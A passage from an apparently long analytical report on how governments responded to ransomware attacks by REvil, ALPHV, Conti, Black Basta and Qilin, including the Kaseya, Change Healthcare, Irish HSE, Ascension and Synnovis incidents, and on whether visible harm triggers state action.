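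Both accounts say that a foreign partner broke in, but Reuters described governments forcing the gang offline, whereas in the Lawfare version the operators fled. The Lawfare version fits 0_neday's posts better, and officials similarly told the Post that the leaders had become too frightened of arrest to continue. It still calls for some caution, because Dmitri Alperovitch had publicly argued for offensive operations like this one, and the evidence about the gang's state of mind is mostly one man's posts. The Reuters story is also open to doubt, because its sources tied REvil to the Colonial attack. Researchers quoted in Computer Weekly's *Multi-government operation targets REvil ransomware group* (2021) objected that this contradicted months of reporting that blamed DarkSide.

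Alperovitch and Ward conclude that governments should exploit criminals' fear of being identified, for example by texting a gang member a copy of his own passport. They add that the threat of prison works best on people who have already made millions. This limits the tactic, because a frightened rich operator can retire on his earnings, while an affiliate who has earned little has less reason to stop.

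### Did Kaseya trigger the response?

If the foreign partner was in REvil's servers before 2 July, the Kaseya attack cannot have prompted the break-in. The published dates conflict:

- Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks* places the FBI's access after the JBS attack in June and before the one on Kaseya.
- Krebs on Security writes that the FBI later announced it had infiltrated the servers before the Kaseya attack.
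- The Post wrote in November 2021 that the break-in happened "in the summer".
- Alperovitch and Ward date it to "earlier this year" in one passage and to July in another.

The length of the delay also hints that the FBI had access before the attack. If it held the key for almost three weeks before 21 July, it had the key within a few days of the attack. It could have gained access that quickly, but earlier access seems more likely. This evidence is weak, though, because journalists may have counted the three weeks from the day of the attack.

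Early access is therefore more likely than not, which weakens the claim that the Kaseya attack crossed a threshold and prompted the government to act against REvil. The JBS attack or ordinary police work could have prompted it instead. The legal basis for military involvement also predated the Kaseya attack. Tom Kellermann, an adviser to the Secret Service, told Reuters that it came from Lisa Monaco's decision, made by early June, to treat attacks on critical infrastructure as a national security matter. Before that, he said, the military "didn't want to have anything to do with it".

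The Kaseya attack probably sped up the US pursuit of REvil. Reuters reported that US attempts to stop the group accelerated after the attack, and prosecutors had a sealed indictment against the alleged attacker by 11 August, less than six weeks later. But, as with Colonial, the victim had called the FBI almost immediately, and Monaco credited that call with helping agents investigate. At most, the evidence shows that three notorious attacks in eight weeks raised the priority of ransomware, and that REvil, responsible for two of them, became the top target.

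If the FBI did have early access, it did not prevent the attack. Someone watching the operators' servers may see little of an affiliate's break-in until the ransomware is running.

### Arrests, money and names

The US Justice Department announced charges against two REvil affiliates on 8 November 2021 in *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya*. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, was charged over the Kaseya attack. Yevgeniy Polyanin, a 28-year-old Russian, was charged over earlier attacks, including some on Texas government bodies in August 2019. The department had seized $6.1 million that it traced to Polyanin, a little under half of the roughly $13 million it said he had extorted. The seized money was about 3% of the $200 million or more that victims had paid REvil.

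The same day, the Treasury sanctioned both men and the cryptocurrency exchange Chatex, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about REvil's leaders. European police announced arrests in Romania and Kuwait. Investigators from more than a dozen countries had helped.

Vasinskyi was in custody because Polish police had arrested him on 8 October as he crossed the border from Ukraine. Wray would not say why he had made the trip. Poland extradited Vasinskyi in 2022. A Texas court later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay over $16 million, according to the US Justice Department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. The government could take Polyanin's money but not arrest him, because he was outside the reach of the US courts.

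Investigators took much longer to identify the alleged leaders. In 2021 German investigators reportedly suspected a yacht-owning Russian known as "Nikolay K." of being a core member. In March 2026 Germany issued international wanted notices for Shchukin and for Anatoly Kravchuk, 43, whom it accuses of being REvil's programmer. German police link the two men to about 130 attacks in Germany. Victims paid a total of nearly €2 million in about two dozen of these attacks, and the damage exceeded €35 million. LB.ua, again citing Der Spiegel, reports that investigators identified the pair by tracing cryptocurrency. A 2023 US court filing had already tied Shchukin to a wallet holding $317,000.

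An extradition case in Armenia shows how uncertain such identifications can be. Armenian police detained a Russian tourist named Aleksandr Ermakov on 28 June 2026 at the request of the United States, which wants a man of that name over REvil attacks. According to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026), his lawyers say the suspect is a different Aleksandr Ermakov, who is reportedly serving a sentence in Russia. They say the US documents omitted the patronymic, the middle name that would tell the two apart.

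### What pressure on Russia achieved

Biden raised the issue of ransomware gangs with Putin when they met in Geneva in June 2021, between the JBS and Kaseya attacks, and again by telephone on 9 July. In October the White House held a meeting on ransomware with some 30 countries but did not invite Russia, as The Hill's *US, allied nations force REvil ransomware group offline* reported.

REvil's disappearance in July may have been the first result of this pressure. But the group was back within two months, and no public evidence suggests that Russian officials tried to stop it.

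In January 2022, after the US requested action against REvil's leader, Russian security officers raided addresses across the country and detained 14 people whom they linked to the gang. This was a departure for Russia, and it is the best evidence that the protection of Russian gangs is conditional, since the authorities could find suspects once they had a reason to.

The reason for the raids is less clear. They came about six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, when Moscow was negotiating with Washington over much larger matters, and a few hackers would have been an easy concession. Cooperation collapsed after the invasion, and the case slowed. Only eight of the 14 suspects went to trial, on charges of illegal payments, and the courts postponed hearings several times.

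In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in a penal colony, Security Affairs reported. In June 2025 the other four received five-year sentences but were released the same day because the judge counted their time in custody. The court also confiscated cars and more than $1 million in cash. According to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025), those four convictions were for trading in stolen card data and were unrelated to REvil's ransomware attacks.

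Four men spent more than three years in detention, and four others went to a penal colony after Russia had lost any diplomatic reason to please the United States. That counts against the idea that the arrests were only for show. The charges may have been narrow simply because Russian prosecutors would have struggled to get evidence from American victims once cooperation ended. Still, no reported Russian conviction concerns Kaseya or JBS, and neither Shchukin nor Kravchuk was among the eight defendants.

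American pressure therefore got some of the gang's members locked up for a while, most likely minor ones, and left the safe haven in place. Russia is unlikely to hand over the two men Germany has named. Jacobs notes in *German police identify REvil and GandCrab mastermind now living in Russia* that the warrants restrict where they can travel. That matters to someone with money to spend abroad, but it would not stop him running another gang from Krasnodar.

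## Change Healthcare, 2024: a larger attack by a gang already raided

The US government acted publicly against ALPHV before the gang's notorious attack, whereas in the Colonial and Kaseya cases it acted afterwards. ALPHV had taken on some of DarkSide's people after the Colonial attack. In December 2023 the FBI broke into ALPHV's network and seized several of its websites. Two months later an ALPHV affiliate locked the computers of Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers, and its parent company paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's operators kept the whole sum, including the affiliate's share, and closed the business within two weeks of the attack. Officials then directed much of their response at the company ALPHV had attacked.

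### The FBI's operation

ALPHV's leak site went offline for about five days starting in the first week of December 2023. Krebs on Security reported that the gang blamed faulty equipment. On 19 December the Justice Department announced that the FBI had got into the gang's network and seized several of its websites, but it announced no arrests. The FBI's Miami office led the operation with help from Europol and police in seven countries.

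The FBI had also built a decryptor, which it offered to more than 500 victims. Dozens had already received help by the day of the announcement, and the department estimated that this had spared victims about $68 million in ransom demands. Officials have since raised that estimate to $99 million, according to Help Net Security's *Two cybersecurity pros get prison time for helping ransomware gang* (2026). The gang probably lost less than that, because victims who pay usually bargain first. One crew of ALPHV affiliates demanded $10 million from a Florida medical-device company and settled for about $1.2 million, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*.

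Within hours of the FBI's seizure notice appearing on ALPHV's leak site, the gang posted its own message saying that it had "unseized" the site. The FBI then took the address back. The site ran on Tor, as REvil's had, and Lawrence Abrams, the founder of BleepingComputer, pointed out that the FBI and the gang both had the private key to its address. Tor sends visitors to whichever copy of a site went up last, so either could redirect them to its own copy.

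This contest mattered little, because ALPHV had already opened another leak site at a new address. It named its first victim there on 13 December and had listed five by the day of the FBI's announcement, according to Sophos' *Law enforcement takes action against ALPHV BlackCat ransomware*. Arete's *ALPHV BlackCat disruption operations resume* (2024) reports that the total had passed 20 by 16 January. The FBI had taken the gang's old address and some of its expected ransoms, but the operators were free and still had their software.

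### New terms for affiliates

The operators also used the "unseized" site to drop every restriction on targets except the ban on attacking Russia and its neighbours. "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere," they wrote. They raised the affiliates' share of each ransom to 90% and said they would no longer give victims discounts. They also promised their best affiliates a separate system in an isolated data centre, according to the translation in *AlphV reacts to law enforcement action by allowing affiliates to attack hospitals* (2023).

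The pay rise suggests that the FBI had hurt ALPHV's operators. Affiliates had generally received 60% to 80%, so the operators were giving up at least half of their cut. They had reason to worry about losing affiliates. Sophos saw several rival gangs offer to publish stolen data for ALPHV's affiliates in the twelve days after the takedown, and one affiliate with an attack under way took its victim's data to another gang's leak site.

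ALPHV's operators stayed in business for another eleven weeks after learning that the FBI had been in their servers, whereas REvil's leaders had quit as soon as they found traces of an intruder in theirs. ALPHV's response counts against the idea that discovering an intrusion is enough to frighten a gang into closing.

The end of the hospital ban was partly a formality. ALPHV had vowed not to attack hospitals, SecurityWeek reported, but its affiliates had been attacking health care anyway. The Justice Department listed health-care facilities among the networks the gang had hit before December. The crew that extorted the medical-device company also leaked patient data from a health-care victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two American Cybersecurity Workers Jailed for BlackCat Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Still, ending the ban meant that affiliates no longer risked losing their accounts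 for breaking a written rule.

### Nine days inside Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. Most of what is publicly known about the attack comes from *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), a statement by UnitedHealth's chief executive to the Senate Finance Committee. Witty had an interest in presenting the company's response favorably, but senators questioned him on it the same day.

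On 12 February 2024 the attacker used a stolen username and password to log in to a web portal that gave Change's staff remote access to their desktops. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. UnitedHealth required it across the company, as Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) pointed out, but nobody had turned it on for this portal. The attacker moved through the network for nine days, copied data, and then encrypted Change's systems on the morning of 21 February.

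UnitedHealth did not know how the attacker had got in, so it cut Change's data centres off from everything else. Witty called this extremely disruptive but said it had kept the ransomware from spreading to the rest of the group. As with Colonial, the victim's own precaution caused some of the outage. The company contacted the FBI within hours and then rebuilt much of Change's technology from scratch, replacing thousands of laptops and a data-centre network.

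Services came back at different speeds:

- Pharmacies had to submit claims by hand at first. By 7 March, 15 days after the attack, 99% of those that used Change could process claims again.
- Medical claims across the country were close to normal by 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, partly because providers had switched to Change's competitors.
- Change's payment processing, which Witty put at about 6% of all payments, was still at only 86% of its earlier level on 1 May.

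Doctors and hospitals had to keep treating patients while their income stopped. Witty mentioned a rural family practice that struggled to pay its staff, and he admitted that UnitedHealth had at first underestimated how much money providers needed.

When Change first reported the breach to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in July 2024, it said the attacker had taken the data of 500 people, the smallest breach that HHS lists publicly. According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, Change had sent about 100 million notices by October, and in July 2025 it put the total at 192.7 million people, which is more than half the US population.

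In May 2024, Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024) reported that the attack would cut UnitedHealth's profit that year by as much as $1.6 billion, more than 70 times the ransom the company paid. That early estimate excludes losses to doctors, hospitals and patients.

The Change Healthcare attack was more serious than the Colonial shutdown by any measure that does not depend on the government's reaction. Parts of the health system had trouble getting paid for more than two months, while the petrol shortages after the Colonial shutdown lasted about a week.

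### The $22 million and the exit scam

On 1 March an address that researchers had already linked to ALPHV received about 350 bitcoins, worth roughly $22 million. Two days later an affiliate calling himself "Notchy" complained on Ramp, a Russian-language criminal forum. He wrote that Change had paid for a decryptor and for the deletion of four terabytes of stolen data, that ALPHV had kept the money and suspended his account, and that he still had the data (Krebs on Security, 2024). UnitedHealth would not confirm the payment at the time, but on 1 May Witty told senators that he had ordered it (Southwick, 2024, *Senators grill UnitedHealth CEO on Change Healthcare cyberattack*).

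The ledger supports Notchy's complaint. Whoever held the 350 bitcoins divided them equally among seven other accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Ransomware group behind Change Healthcare attack goes dark*. A normal payout, like the Colonial one, would have sent a large part to the affiliate and a small part to the operators. The equal split does not match any commission that ALPHV advertised.

ALPHV's operators did not pay him. On 5 March their representative on Ramp wrote that they had been "screwed by the feds" and had decided to close the project, and offered the source code for sale at $5 million. An FBI seizure notice appeared on their leak site. Fabian Wosar of Emsisoft, who had matched BlackMatter's encryption code to DarkSide's in 2021, compared the page's code with that of the genuine December notice and concluded that the gang had copied it. Britain's National Crime Agency and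 the US Justice Department both denied any part in a seizure. *More woes for Change Healthcare and patients* (2024) reports that Ramp's administrator banned ALPHV from the forum.

This is among the clearest publicly documented cases of an exit scam disguised as a police raid. It also makes DarkSide's 2021 closing message a little harder to believe, because that message blamed the authorities too, and some of the same people may have written both messages.

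The new commission had made cheating more tempting. If Notchy was on the 90% rate, the operators were owed about $2.2 million of the ransom, and they made ten times that by keeping it all. At the older 80% rate, they would have made five times their share. Nobody has published his terms.

### A second demand for the same data

UnitedHealth had paid at least partly to protect patients' data, a goal that Witty said had guided all his decisions about the ransom. A former ALPHV administrator told DataBreaches.Net that Change did receive a decryptor. But Notchy still had the data, and the operators had just given him a reason to use it.

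By 8 April the affiliate had listed Change on another dark-web site and was threatening to sell the data unless the company paid him as well. Later that month UnitedHealth confirmed that the attack had compromised patient data. ADA News' *UnitedHealth CEO testifies at Senate cyberattack hearing* mentions 22 screenshots of files in connection with the confirmation. Witty told senators that the company had so far found no doctors' charts or full medical histories among the stolen files.

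Paying a ransom to have stolen data deleted works only if everyone who holds a copy deletes it. ALPHV was about to abandon its brand, so Change could no longer rely on the gang's wish to keep a reputation for honouring deals.

### What the government did

The government's public response had several parts, and most of them were not aimed at ALPHV.

HHS announced on 5 March that it was helping providers with payment processing and other financial support. By 26 April, UnitedHealth had advanced providers more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans. About a third of the loans went to hospitals and clinics that serve the poorest patients. The money filled a gap in providers' cash flow, but they would have to repay the loans.

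HHS also opened an investigation into whether Change and UnitedHealth had broken HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The department's account of the investigation, last reviewed in August 2025, gives no result. Such cases move slowly. HHS settled with OSF Healthcare for $552,250 only in July 2026, over a 2021 ransomware attack that exposed the records of about 54,000 people, according to Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*. Nebraska's attorney general has separately sued over the Change breach, and a court has let the case go ahead, HIPAA Journal reports.

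House and Senate committees questioned Witty on 1 May. According to AAMC's *Congressional Committees Hold Hearings on Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Attack*, members asked mostly about the missing login protection, the number of patients affected and the unpaid providers. Some senators also asked whether UnitedHealth had become so large that one break-in could stop payments across the country. Witty told the Senate committee that he supported mandatory minimum security standards for health care.

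The FBI, CISA and HHS updated their public warning about ALPHV on 27 February, six days after the attack, and urged health-care organisations to strengthen their defences. The State Department was offering up to $10 million for information about ALPHV's affiliates, but it had already been doing so in December 2023, before the attack.

None of these measures took anything from the gang, though the reward may have bought some information. After Colonial and Kaseya, the government had also lectured companies about security, but it had recovered a ransom and helped to hack a gang's servers too. The response to Change looks different because ALPHV shut itself down before anyone could raid it a second time, and because the FBI had already used its access to the gang's network in December. The government may also have acted in secret, as it did against REvil for months.

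### Whether anyone recovered the ransom

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of the ransom was recovered. Several weeks after the payment, ALPHV was still laundering the money, according to CyberScoop's *ALPHV steps up laundering of Change Healthcare ransom payments*. Two months after paying, Witty thanked the FBI for its work but mentioned no returned money. Press accounts of the ALPHV prosecutions in 2026 list what prosecutors seized from one of the defendants, but don't mention any Change money. Officials usually announce recoveries, so their silence suggests, but does not prove, that the gang kept the ransom.

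The comparison with Colonial casts doubt on the idea that a fast report to the FBI is what gets a ransom back. UnitedHealth reported the attack within hours, and the FBI had been inside ALPHV's network two months earlier, yet the operators still divided the coins and started moving them. The Colonial recovery may have depended more on one affiliate's carelessness with his key than on the speed of the report or the size of the emergency.

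### The people who went to prison

US courts sentenced three Americans in 2026 for working with ALPHV, and all three had worked for companies that helped ransomware victims. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at DigitalMint, which negotiated with gangs on behalf of victims. From April 2023 the three attacked five businesses with ALPHV's ransomware. Only one, a medical-device company, paid a ransom, and the three gave ALPHV's operators 20% of it.

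Martino also betrayed his own clients. While negotiating for five victims, he told ALPHV how much their insurance would cover and how much they were willing to pay, according to The Hacker News' *Ransomware Negotiator Gets 70 Months in Prison for Aiding BlackCat Attacks* (2026). Officials said he helped take more than $75 million from victims, according to Holt's *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* (2026). That is more than the FBI first estimated its decryptor had saved.

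Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison, and Martino received 70 months. Prosecutors seized $10 million in assets from Martino, including a food truck and a fishing boat, and the court was due to consider restitution on 17 September 2026. Goldberg had fled abroad, and the FBI followed him through ten countries.

These cases concern attacks in 2023, and none of the three defendants was charged over the Change attack. They were affiliates whom American courts could reach. The REvil cases were similar: police caught an affiliate who crossed a border, while the alleged leaders stayed in Russia.

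### Did the raid provoke the attack?

One reading of these events is that the FBI's operation made things worse by provoking the gang to lift its ban on attacking hospitals, which led to the attack on Change. The best evidence for this is the February 2024 update to *#StopRansomware* (2023), in which the FBI, CISA and HHS wrote that health care had been the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims ALPHV had named since mid-December, "likely in response" to the operators' post. The judgement is more credible because the FBI had no obvious motive to suggest that its own operation had brought on attacks against hospitals.

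It is still thin evidence. The agencies gave no figure for health care's share of victims before or after the post, so the sector may have ranked high already. Some of the nearly 70 victims on the leak site must also have lost their files before 19 December, and a longer list of hospitals could mean only that more of them were refusing to pay.

The argument is even weaker for Change. Change is a payments company, not a hospital, so the old rule might not have protected it. ALPHV's operators had also said in 2022 that they could not control whom their affiliates attacked. The affiliate broke in with a stolen password through an unprotected portal, which looks more like using the access he had than setting out to punish the health system. However, he had nine days inside the network to find out whose it was, and by then no rule required him to stop.

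The other reading is that the operation worked, though slowly. It cost affiliates money, sent some of them to rivals and forced the operators to pay the rest more. When a very large ransom arrived, the operators took the money because their brand was already damaged and they had less to lose. Will Thomas, a security researcher and instructor at the SANS Institute, told CyberScoop that affiliates had probably lost millions to the FBI's decryptor and that the closure did not surprise him. *Fake seizure notice appears on AlphV site* (Dissent, 2024) quotes a source who had worked with ALPHV as saying that the operators were already planning a rebrand, which the row over Change may have hastened.

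That source is anonymous and had just fallen out with the gang. The operators may also have planned a rebrand for reasons unrelated to the FBI, since people from the same circle had already dropped two names in 2021. And $22 million was enough to tempt even operators whose business was healthy. ALPHV was still naming victims in early 2024 at roughly its long-run average rate, which suggests the gang was not collapsing.

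The two readings are compatible, because one explains why the affiliate attacked and the other why the operators left. In the most natural account, which combines them, the operation drove affiliates away, and the operators lifted the rules and raised the commission to keep the rest. Those terms made an attack like this one more likely and gave the operators more to gain by stealing the proceeds. This account is plausible, but every step after the first rests on guesses about motives.

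Better evidence on a few points would show how much each reading explains:

- **When the affiliate joined ALPHV, and when he obtained the Change login.** If he had the login before 19 December, or was already attacking hospitals, the operators' post probably changed little. If he came over from a rival after the commission went up, the provocation reading gains a lot.
- **How many health-care organisations ALPHV attacked each month, including those that paid, compared with other gangs.** A rise at ALPHV alone would point to the post. A similar rise everywhere would point to something else, such as easier break-ins.
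- **What the operators earned between December and February.** Payments to their known Bitcoin addresses would show whether the business was shrinking before Change paid.
- **Whether they were already cheating other affiliates.** Dissent's source had heard of others with unpaid shares, but said that the operators had settled with them within a day or so. Earlier thefts would mean that the exit was under way before the $22 million arrived.

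The FBI may know some of this, since it was watching the gang's network in late 2023. It has published very little about what it saw there after the raid.

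## Hospital attacks in Ireland, the United States and London

The attack on Change Healthcare mostly stopped doctors and hospitals from getting paid, but three others interrupted treatment. They hit Ireland's public health service in May 2021, the American hospital chain Ascension in May 2024, and Synnovis, a London blood-testing firm, in June 2024. At least in public, governments did less to the gangs responsible in the year after these attacks than the United States did after Colonial and Kaseya, which suggests that harm to patients is not enough to bring on a concentrated response. Qilin, the gang that attacked Synnovis, later became the most active in the world.

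### Ireland's refusal and Conti's free key

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. The attacker explored the network for eight weeks and released Conti ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the day after DarkSide told its affiliates that it was closing. The timeline is from the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

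The HSE switched off its whole network to contain the attack, so hospitals also lost systems that the ransomware had not reached. Staff went back to pen and paper. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled services. The state auditor found in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that radiotherapy stopped at five centres and that the health service had to arrange urgent treatment in private hospitals. Ireland's Department of Health and one Dublin hospital had spotted the same attacker a day earlier and prevented most of their computers from being locked.

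Conti demanded almost $20 million. The government and the HSE announced on the day of the attack that they would not pay, and the HSE never negotiated. Six days later the attacker posted a link to a working decryption key for free. PwC dates this to 20 May and the auditor to 21 May. The later date may be when the HSE's security contractor confirmed that the key worked.

Conti still wanted a ransom to delete the patient data it had stolen, according to *HHS Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyberattack* (2022). The HSE had meanwhile obtained a High Court order barring anyone from sharing the data. Nobody outside the gang knows why it released the key. It may have feared a reaction like the one to the Colonial Pipeline attack, or realized that the HSE, which refused to negotiate, would never buy the key.

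PwC thought that without the key, recovery would have taken considerably longer and the HSE would probably have lost some data permanently, because it copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally. Even with the key, the HSE did not finish decrypting its servers until 21 September. The attack cost it €51 million in 2021, well over twice the ransom, not counting staff time or the costs to hospitals that the state funds but does not run.

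The Irish police responded about 16 weeks after the attack. In Garda Síochána's *Several Domains Used in Ransomware Attacks Seized* (2021), the force announced that it had taken over web domains that the gang used in its attacks, so that infected computers connected to the police instead of the criminals. The Irish Times' *Gardaí seize infrastructure from HSE cyber attack gang* reported that 753 attempts to connect had come in from around the world by the day of the announcement. The police believed that intercepting each one had probably prevented a ransomware attack. That is probably an overestimate, because many early infections never lead to ransomware. Still, a small country's police had dealt the gang a real blow, and they probably would not have done so without the attack on the HSE.

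It did not stop Conti, which carried on under its own name into 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did more damage, because a Ukrainian affiliate angry about the war leaked the gang's internal chats, as The Record recalled three years later. The Conti name disappeared in 2022.

Many of Conti's members probably stayed in ransomware, since Conti's traced payments overlap with those of three later gangs, Black Basta, Royal and Akira. German police seized the servers of Royal, by then also called BlackSuit, in July 2025, four years after the Irish attack. The police announcement, LKA Niedersachsen's *Ermittlungserfolg der Staatsanwaltschaft Verden und des Landeskriminalamt (LKA) Niedersachsen*, reports 184 victims and more than $500 million in damage but does not mention Conti. Akira was still among the ten most active gangs in 2026.

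### What Black Basta said to itself about Ascension

On 8 May 2024 Ascension, a Catholic chain with 140 hospitals in 19 American states, announced that a cyber attack had forced it to work without its normal systems. Ambulances went to other hospitals and staff lost access to electronic patient records. A nurse wrote on Reddit that it had taken six hours to move one patient to end-of-life care and get morphine orders. A member of Black Basta, the gang responsible, shared the post with his colleagues, according to *Black Basta's rapid collapse* (Barracuda, 2025).

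We know this because someone leaked the gang's chats in February 2025. The Record counted just under 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024. In them, criminals privately discussed whether they had gone too far, so the messages are better evidence about the visibility threshold than a gang's public posts. However, SecurityWeek warned that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a comment is sincere or sarcastic.

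By 9 May, a day after Ascension's announcement, the gang was already debating how to limit the trouble. Its leader, who used the name "gg", wrote that "100% of the FBI and CISA are obliged to get involved". A member called "tinker", who wanted to handle the negotiation, gave several reasons to worry:

- If a patient died, he expected the authorities to classify the attack as terrorism.
- He believed that the US National Security Agency had attacked the servers of TrickBot, an older criminal network, and he knew that the FBI had taken down another called Qakbot.
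- Black Basta had ties to Conti, which was under sanctions, so Ascension might not be able to pay at all.
- After Colonial, he argued, Putin had wanted to calm things down, and the Russian authorities had gone after ransomware gangs as a result.

*BlackBasta Leaks* (BushidoToken, 2025), a security researcher's close reading of the chats, is the source for the second and third of these, and SecurityWeek is the source for the last. Tinker's view of Colonial is one man's opinion, but it fits the arrests of alleged REvil members in January 2022. He feared American agencies, and also that the American government would become angry enough to make Moscow act.

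He advised giving Ascension a free decryptor and demanding money only for the stolen data. The gang did offer the decryptor. BushidoToken points out that Conti had done the same in Ireland, and some of the same people may have been involved both times.

The chats showed some guilt as well as fear. "We are pentesters, not murderers," gg wrote, referring to people companies pay to test their security. He then changed the gang's policy, according to The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs*. But it is doubtful that the gang cared much about hospitals. eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks* describes a November 2023 exchange in which a colleague offered gg access to a Catholic health-care facility and asked whether it bothered him that it was a church. He said no. In another negotiation, the gang told a health-care provider that it had only wanted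 the data and never meant to cause cancelled operations.

So the gang believed there was something like a threshold of harm that would provoke a response, and within a day it had a plan to get back below it. Giving away the decryption key reduced the harm that drew attention, and the gang could still make money from the stolen files. If other gangs reason this way, fear of a response protects some patients but does not shrink the gangs.

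### Black Basta's collapse

The visible American response was an advisory on how Black Basta broke into networks, which CISA and the FBI published within four days of Ascension's announcement. *CISA Advisory #StopRansomware Black Basta* (2024) reproduces the advisory, which covered attacks on about 500 organisations, so the agencies must have prepared most of it before they knew about Ascension. No government announced a seizure of the gang's servers in the nine months before the leak.

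The gang fell apart anyway. Key members left for a rival called Cactus or for other groups in early 2025, and some operators took ransoms without providing a working decryptor, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*. The leaker claimed to be punishing the gang for attacking Russian banks, which broke the usual rule among ransomware gangs against Russian targets. Nobody has established who the leaker was or whether they belonged to the gang. A government could have been behind the leak, but there is no public evidence of that, and quarrels and exit scams had ended many gangs before.

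The leader seems to have come close to arrest. *Black Basta exposed* (2025) reports that one key member told colleagues he had escaped the police in mid-2024 with the help of influential people. He may have been boasting, but if the claim is true, the escape came within weeks of the Ascension attack, and protection mattered more than notoriety.

### Synnovis and a death in London

Synnovis tests blood for hospitals and family doctors, mostly in south-east London. Ransomware from the Qilin gang disabled its systems on 3 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Ascension attack, and the gang reportedly demanded $50 million. Hospitals could not match blood for transfusions as quickly as usual, so they used more of the blood types that suit almost any patient, and shortages worsened across England.

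Manx Radio reports 1,100 delayed cancer treatments, more than 1,000 postponed operations and 2,000 cancelled outpatient appointments. TechNadu reports over 10,000 cancelled appointments. Manx Radio's lower appointment figure may be an early count.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. A year later, in June 2025, the hospital trust confirmed that its investigation had found that several factors contributed to the death, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). The trust did not say that the patient would otherwise have lived.

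This was the event that tinker had feared, and no government is known to have treated it as terrorism. The delay may be part of the reason. People notice fuel shortages at once, but connecting one death to one late test result takes a long investigation, and by then the public has stopped paying attention to the attack. If a threshold depends on public notice, deaths in hospitals may be surprisingly unlikely to meet it.

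Britain announced no arrest, charge or sanction against Qilin's members in the two years after the attack. Adaptive Security's *Qilin Ransomware* (2026), a security vendor's guide, reports finding no sanction, indictment or joint government warning aimed at the gang by August 2026. Britain did, however, sanction the people behind Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, in July 2026 as part of a package against Russian networks (FCDO, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*).

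### Qilin's growth

Qilin appeared in 2022 and was a middling gang when it attacked Synnovis in London. By Adaptive Security's count, it claimed 1,358 victims between April 2025 and March 2026, up 443% from about 250 in the previous twelve months, which included the London attack. Krebs (2026), in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?*, counted at least 365 victims in the three months to early November 2026.

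These are names on a leak site, which is an imperfect measure. Ransom income is a better one, but the estimates conflict. The security company Rapid7 estimated that Qilin made $193 million between July 2025 and March 2026, according to Cybernews' *Qilin hacker caught in Japan and handed over to Germany*. German police put the ransoms paid at just over $140 million since 2024 or earlier, which probably includes only the payments they could confirm. Both amounts are well above the $90 million that DarkSide collected before Colonial.

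Much of Qilin's growth seems to have little to do with the Synnovis attack. Arete's *Malware Spotlight* traces it to the second quarter of 2025, when Qilin exploited flaws in a common security device and reportedly tried to recruit affiliates who had worked for RansomHub, a rival. Qilin also pays affiliates at least 80% of each ransom. The notoriety of the Synnovis attack did not deter those affiliates.

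According to CybelAngel's *Qilin Ransomware*, the Qilin gang also broke into Covenant Health, which runs hospitals in New England, in May 2025, and the breach exposed the records of 478,188 people.

This is strong evidence against the simple form of the threshold claim. Qilin caused serious, well-publicised harm in a rich country with capable police and intelligence agencies, yet it grew more than fivefold over the next two years.

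### The arrest in Osaka

Germany eventually pursued Qilin, but over a different attack. In September 2024 the gang attacked a logistics company in North Rhine-Westphalia and reportedly demanded about $165,000. Münten reports in *NRW gelingt historischer Erfolg gegen russische Hackergruppe* that a small clue from that case let the state's police infiltrate the gang and watch it for months. They read its messages, followed its cryptocurrency and learned that a core member was planning a holiday in Japan. Japanese police arrested the man, a 28-year-old Russian, in May 2026 and sent him to Germany in October.

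The investigators have since issued wanted notices for three more of the gang's eight core members, who live in Russia, where German police cannot arrest them, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Behörden gelingt Schlag gegen russisches Hacker-Netz*. The state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, presented the infiltration as a historic first. It may have been a first for German police, but an allied agency had infiltrated REvil's servers in 2021, and the FBI had infiltrated ALPHV's in 2023.

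Police followed a lead from an attack that hardly anyone outside the company would have noticed, when Qilin was still fairly small, so the investigation does not look like a response to attacks crossing a threshold. The gang's later size may have won the investigation more support, but there is no public account of this.

It is too early to say how much the arrest hurt Qilin. The gang kept attacking after May, but its members may not have known then why their colleague had disappeared. German officials went public on 7 October, and dpa-AFX's *NRW gelingt Schlag gegen berüchtigte russische Hackergruppe* reports that Reul said the gang could no longer trust its own people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) reports that Qilin claimed 78 victims in November, 40% fewer than in October. Affiliates could have left because they feared the police,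 but the drop could also be ordinary variation or the result of competition from N0n, a new gang that ranked first that month.

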